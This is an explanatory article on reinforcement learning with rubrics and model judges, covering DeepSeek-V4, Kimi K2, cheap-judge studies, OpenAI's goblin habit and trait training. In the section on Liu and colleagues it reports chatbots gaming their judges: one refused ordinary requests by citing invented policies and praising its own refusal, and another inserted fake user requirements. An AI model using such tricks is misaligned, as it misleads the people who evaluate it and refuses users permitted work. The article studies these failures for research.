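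A rubric can contain the same biases as a reward model, though they are easier to see in a rubric. In *AMARIS* (2026), a model looks for flaws in the rubric and suggests changes. One example in its prompt is a rubric that rewards verbosity, where the suggested fix is to deduct a point for any reply over three paragraphs unless the user asked for more. The sample rubric in the same prompt gives 1 point for acknowledging the user's premise and deducts 2 for sycophancy. When the premise is false, the judge has to tell polite acknowledgement from agreement, which is hard even for people.

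Some developers handle response length separately from the rubric. In the experiments for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on reward hacking with rubrics, responses longer than 4,096 tokens lost reward, with the penalty growing steadily to 0.5 at 8,192 tokens.

### DeepSeek-V4 and other recent models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model. The company prepared training data with rubrics and had this model evaluate the responses. The policy itself serves as the reward model, so the same network writes and judges responses, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both.

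DeepSeek says the model's reasoning makes its scores highly robust, and that the method performs better while using only a minimal set of varied human annotations. In its description of the method, the company gives no figures for either claim and doesn't say how many annotations it used.

DeepSeek had already replaced much of the human rating, since it trained R1's helpfulness reward model on another model's choices. The newer method removes that separate reward model, so the judge's reasoning can affect each reward directly.

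A model that judges itself may not notice its own mistakes. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with a copy of the original model as the judge. After training, the model did worse on difficult medical questions, even though the judge had agreed fairly well with stronger judges on sample responses. But this judge was small and didn't change during training, whereas DeepSeek trains a much larger judge along with the policy. The result therefore doesn't refute DeepSeek's claim, but it is a reason to want evidence for it.

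DeepSeek also changed how it combines different kinds of reward. Instead of mixing them in one reinforcement learning run, it trained separate specialist models for areas such as maths, coding and instruction following. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them by minimising

Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

Here π is the final model, πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This may avoid some of the conflict between maths and chat training, but it could pass on any odd habits a judge has reinforced in a specialist. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model released in September, says that the model's post-training used the same methods and that all the substantial changes were in the data.

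Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a similar split a year earlier. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint stage of reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a summary of the report, automatic checks set the reward for maths, code and logic puzzles. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model acted as the judge and compared pairs of its own responses using rubrics. People annotated some of the rubrics, and the developers kept updating the judge with results from tasks with checkable answers.

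*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes an unrelated family of models trained more on the results of their actions. For the largest model, the developers trained specialist models for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each specialist acted in an environment such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The developers then merged the specialists' weights, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned the merged model on examples.

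Developers can sometimes build preference comparisons without raters. Two of the smaller K2-Horizon models tended to repeat themselves endlessly after long training, so their developers made preference pairs from the models' own looping responses and trained the models to avoid looping.

All these developers release their models' weights, so their methods may not be typical of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The reports show that a capable chatbot can get most of its rewards from automatic checks and model judges, but they don't compare the result with the same chatbot trained on people's ratings.

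### How a policy learned to fool its judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They repeated the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues had used to study over-optimisation, with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, from 0 to 9, then used these judges to train three small chatbots for up to 1,200 steps.

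Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The table compares each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) with what happened in training:

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold judge's view of the trained chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
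| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

With the first three judges, the chatbots earned higher and higher rewards in training while the gold judge came to rate them poorly. Larger judges without reasoning delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. The reasoning judge that learned from the gold judge's reasoning seemed to solve the problem.

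Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 of the trained Llama chatbot's responses and found that it consistently used the same strategy. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the chatbot refused, claiming that the platform's policy didn't allow it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct and well explained, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

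The gold judge gave such responses high scores, even though the researchers had written its instructions to guard against similar tricks. Further changes aimed at this trick also failed. The small judge had learned to reason like the gold judge, so it probably had the same weakness. The chatbot practised against the small judge and found a trick that worked on both.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in the training. In the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares responses, the Llama chatbot beat the standard response 89.6% of the time, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the section with difficult requests, the Llama chatbot scored only 39.1%. The other two chatbots did much worse on Arena-Hard, so the trick didn't always transfer.

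In another experiment, the judge compared pairs of responses instead of scoring each one. This took about six times as long. The trained chatbot learned to add to the user's request requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and marked the other response down. The chatbot scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

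Rubrics written by the gold judge improved a small judge's agreement but didn't stop the reward hacking. The small judge used the rubric as guidance for one overall score, so the experiment doesn't show whether judging each criterion separately would make reward hacking harder.

### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner and colleagues asked a different question, whether developers need an expensive judge for rubric training, and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights on medical, legal and financial requests. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the results, and the researchers averaged their scores.

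Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, was one of the best training judges. On average, it produced 95% of the improvement that the best judge in each comparison did. The researchers estimated that grading 1,000 medical responses would cost $0.45 with Gemma, compared with $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the saving came from lower prices per token.

Very cheap or weak judges were less reliable. The cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy captured 82% of the improvement overall, but only 46% on the full medical test. Training with LFM2 24B, a judge whose ratings often differed from those of the stronger judges, left the smallest Qwen model well below its original score.

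The judge that agreed most with the stronger models didn't always produce the best policy. GPT-oss-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-weight model scored 0.37 on the medical test after training with GPT-oss-20B and 0.46 after training with Grok. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that their 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge as closely as the best reasoning judge did, yet policies trained with it ended up with much lower gold scores. A judge's agreement on fixed test responses is a poor guide to how well it will work in training, because training produces new kinds of response that the test doesn't contain.

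The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues planned runs of 101 steps, while the chatbots in the other study improved slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps, when their scores jumped. A trick that takes that long to find would not appear in a short run. Plesner and colleagues also gave the judge specific criteria to check, which may make it harder for a persuasive refusal to score well. They acknowledge they didn't run a dedicated test for reward hacking, and they cite the earlier study as evidence that policies can exploit a judge's biases.

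The title *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is therefore too broad. A cheap judge can work well in a short training run with detailed rubrics, but it may not stay reliable in a much longer one. Both studies also used language models as the final standard of quality. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Opus 4.6's medical verdicts and found no mistakes, but the sample was tiny.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

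The researchers in the Llama experiment could stop training and examine the results, but a developer that releases one model after another may reinforce a habit for months before finding its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, a growing tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1. This didn't seem alarming at the time. The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and a second investigation found that the words were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Under its instructions, responses were to be enthusiastic about knowledge and playful in their language.

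The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with those words higher. The company had wanted playful language and unknowingly rewarded one particular form of it. It doesn't say whether the reward came from a model judge or another kind of grader.

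The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. All the personalities share the same weights, so training one can change the others.

Reusing responses as training data probably spread the habit further. Developers often use a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, including for later models. Suppose 1% of responses mention a goblin and reinforcement learning doubles this to 2%. If some of those responses become training examples, the next model may start at 2% and reach 4% after training with the same reward, and the one after that may reach 8%. Removing the reward then stops the doubling, but the next model may still start at 8% because its training examples contain the habit.

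OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the frog mentions were justified. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, its programming tool.

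This evidence is unusually good for a released product because it links the habit to one personality, one reward and the data for a later model. But OpenAI investigated its own models, and it reports no experiment in which it trained the same model without the reward, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from reinforcement learning and how much from reused responses.

### Training on a few good habits

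Earlier experiments had shown that a model that learns to cheat can start to misbehave in other situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether helpful behaviour can spread in the same way. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for a good response to each conversation.

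They replaced 5% of the ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on ordinary data using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics including deception, reward hacking and health advice. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

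In one example, a user was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, without seeing a doctor and asked only for calming films. The model trained on ordinary data suggested films. The other model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and advised the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist, then suggested films for someone already under medical supervision.

To separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of the reward, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven, so the reward criteria mattered more than the conversation topics.

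A model trained to show the traits only in health conversations also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test with impossible programming tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This spread to other subjects resembles the spread of the goblins, but here the researchers were looking for it and had a matched model for comparison.

Some of the improvement came from greater caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. In cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real ChatGPT use, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The benefit for ordinary users may therefore be smaller than the headline result suggests.

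OpenAI trained the models, chose the traits and ran the tests, many of which are internal. The matched comparison is strong evidence that the reward changed these models' behaviour, but independent researchers would need to repeat it with other models to show how general the effect is. Many of the evaluations may also measure traits close to those being trained, such as honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and suggest that these shared tendencies may explain why the training works so broadly.

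### The work that people still do

People now make fewer of the individual judgements, but their remaining decisions affect more responses. In InstructGPT's training, one rater's choice concerned a few responses to one prompt. A criterion in a rubric can affect every response that a policy writes to that prompt, and a trait such as caution can affect responses to thousands of prompts. In the ibuprofen example, someone has to decide that advice to see a pharmacist earns 3 points and flattery loses 2, and different weights would train the chatbot to behave differently.

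These decisions, like the choice of raters, may let a few researchers or hired experts set standards for everyone. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the choice of values for AI systems needs public discussion and their 15 traits are only a starting point. If a company publishes its written criteria, people outside it can at least see what it is rewarding.

People also check and calibrate the judges. DeepSeek still needed some human annotations, and experts reviewed Opus 4.6's medical verdicts. Models are taking over part of this work too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge to match the median scores of several leading models before the judge starts giving rewards. Using the median reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but the leading models may share some mistakes, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did when both misjudged the false refusals.

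Automatic scores are least useful for problems that nobody has thought to measure. Liu and colleagues discovered the invented policies by reading responses that their best judge had scored highly. OpenAI's expert testers had sensed that something was off before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The goblins didn't show up as a sudden change in any evaluation or training measurement. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to count those too.
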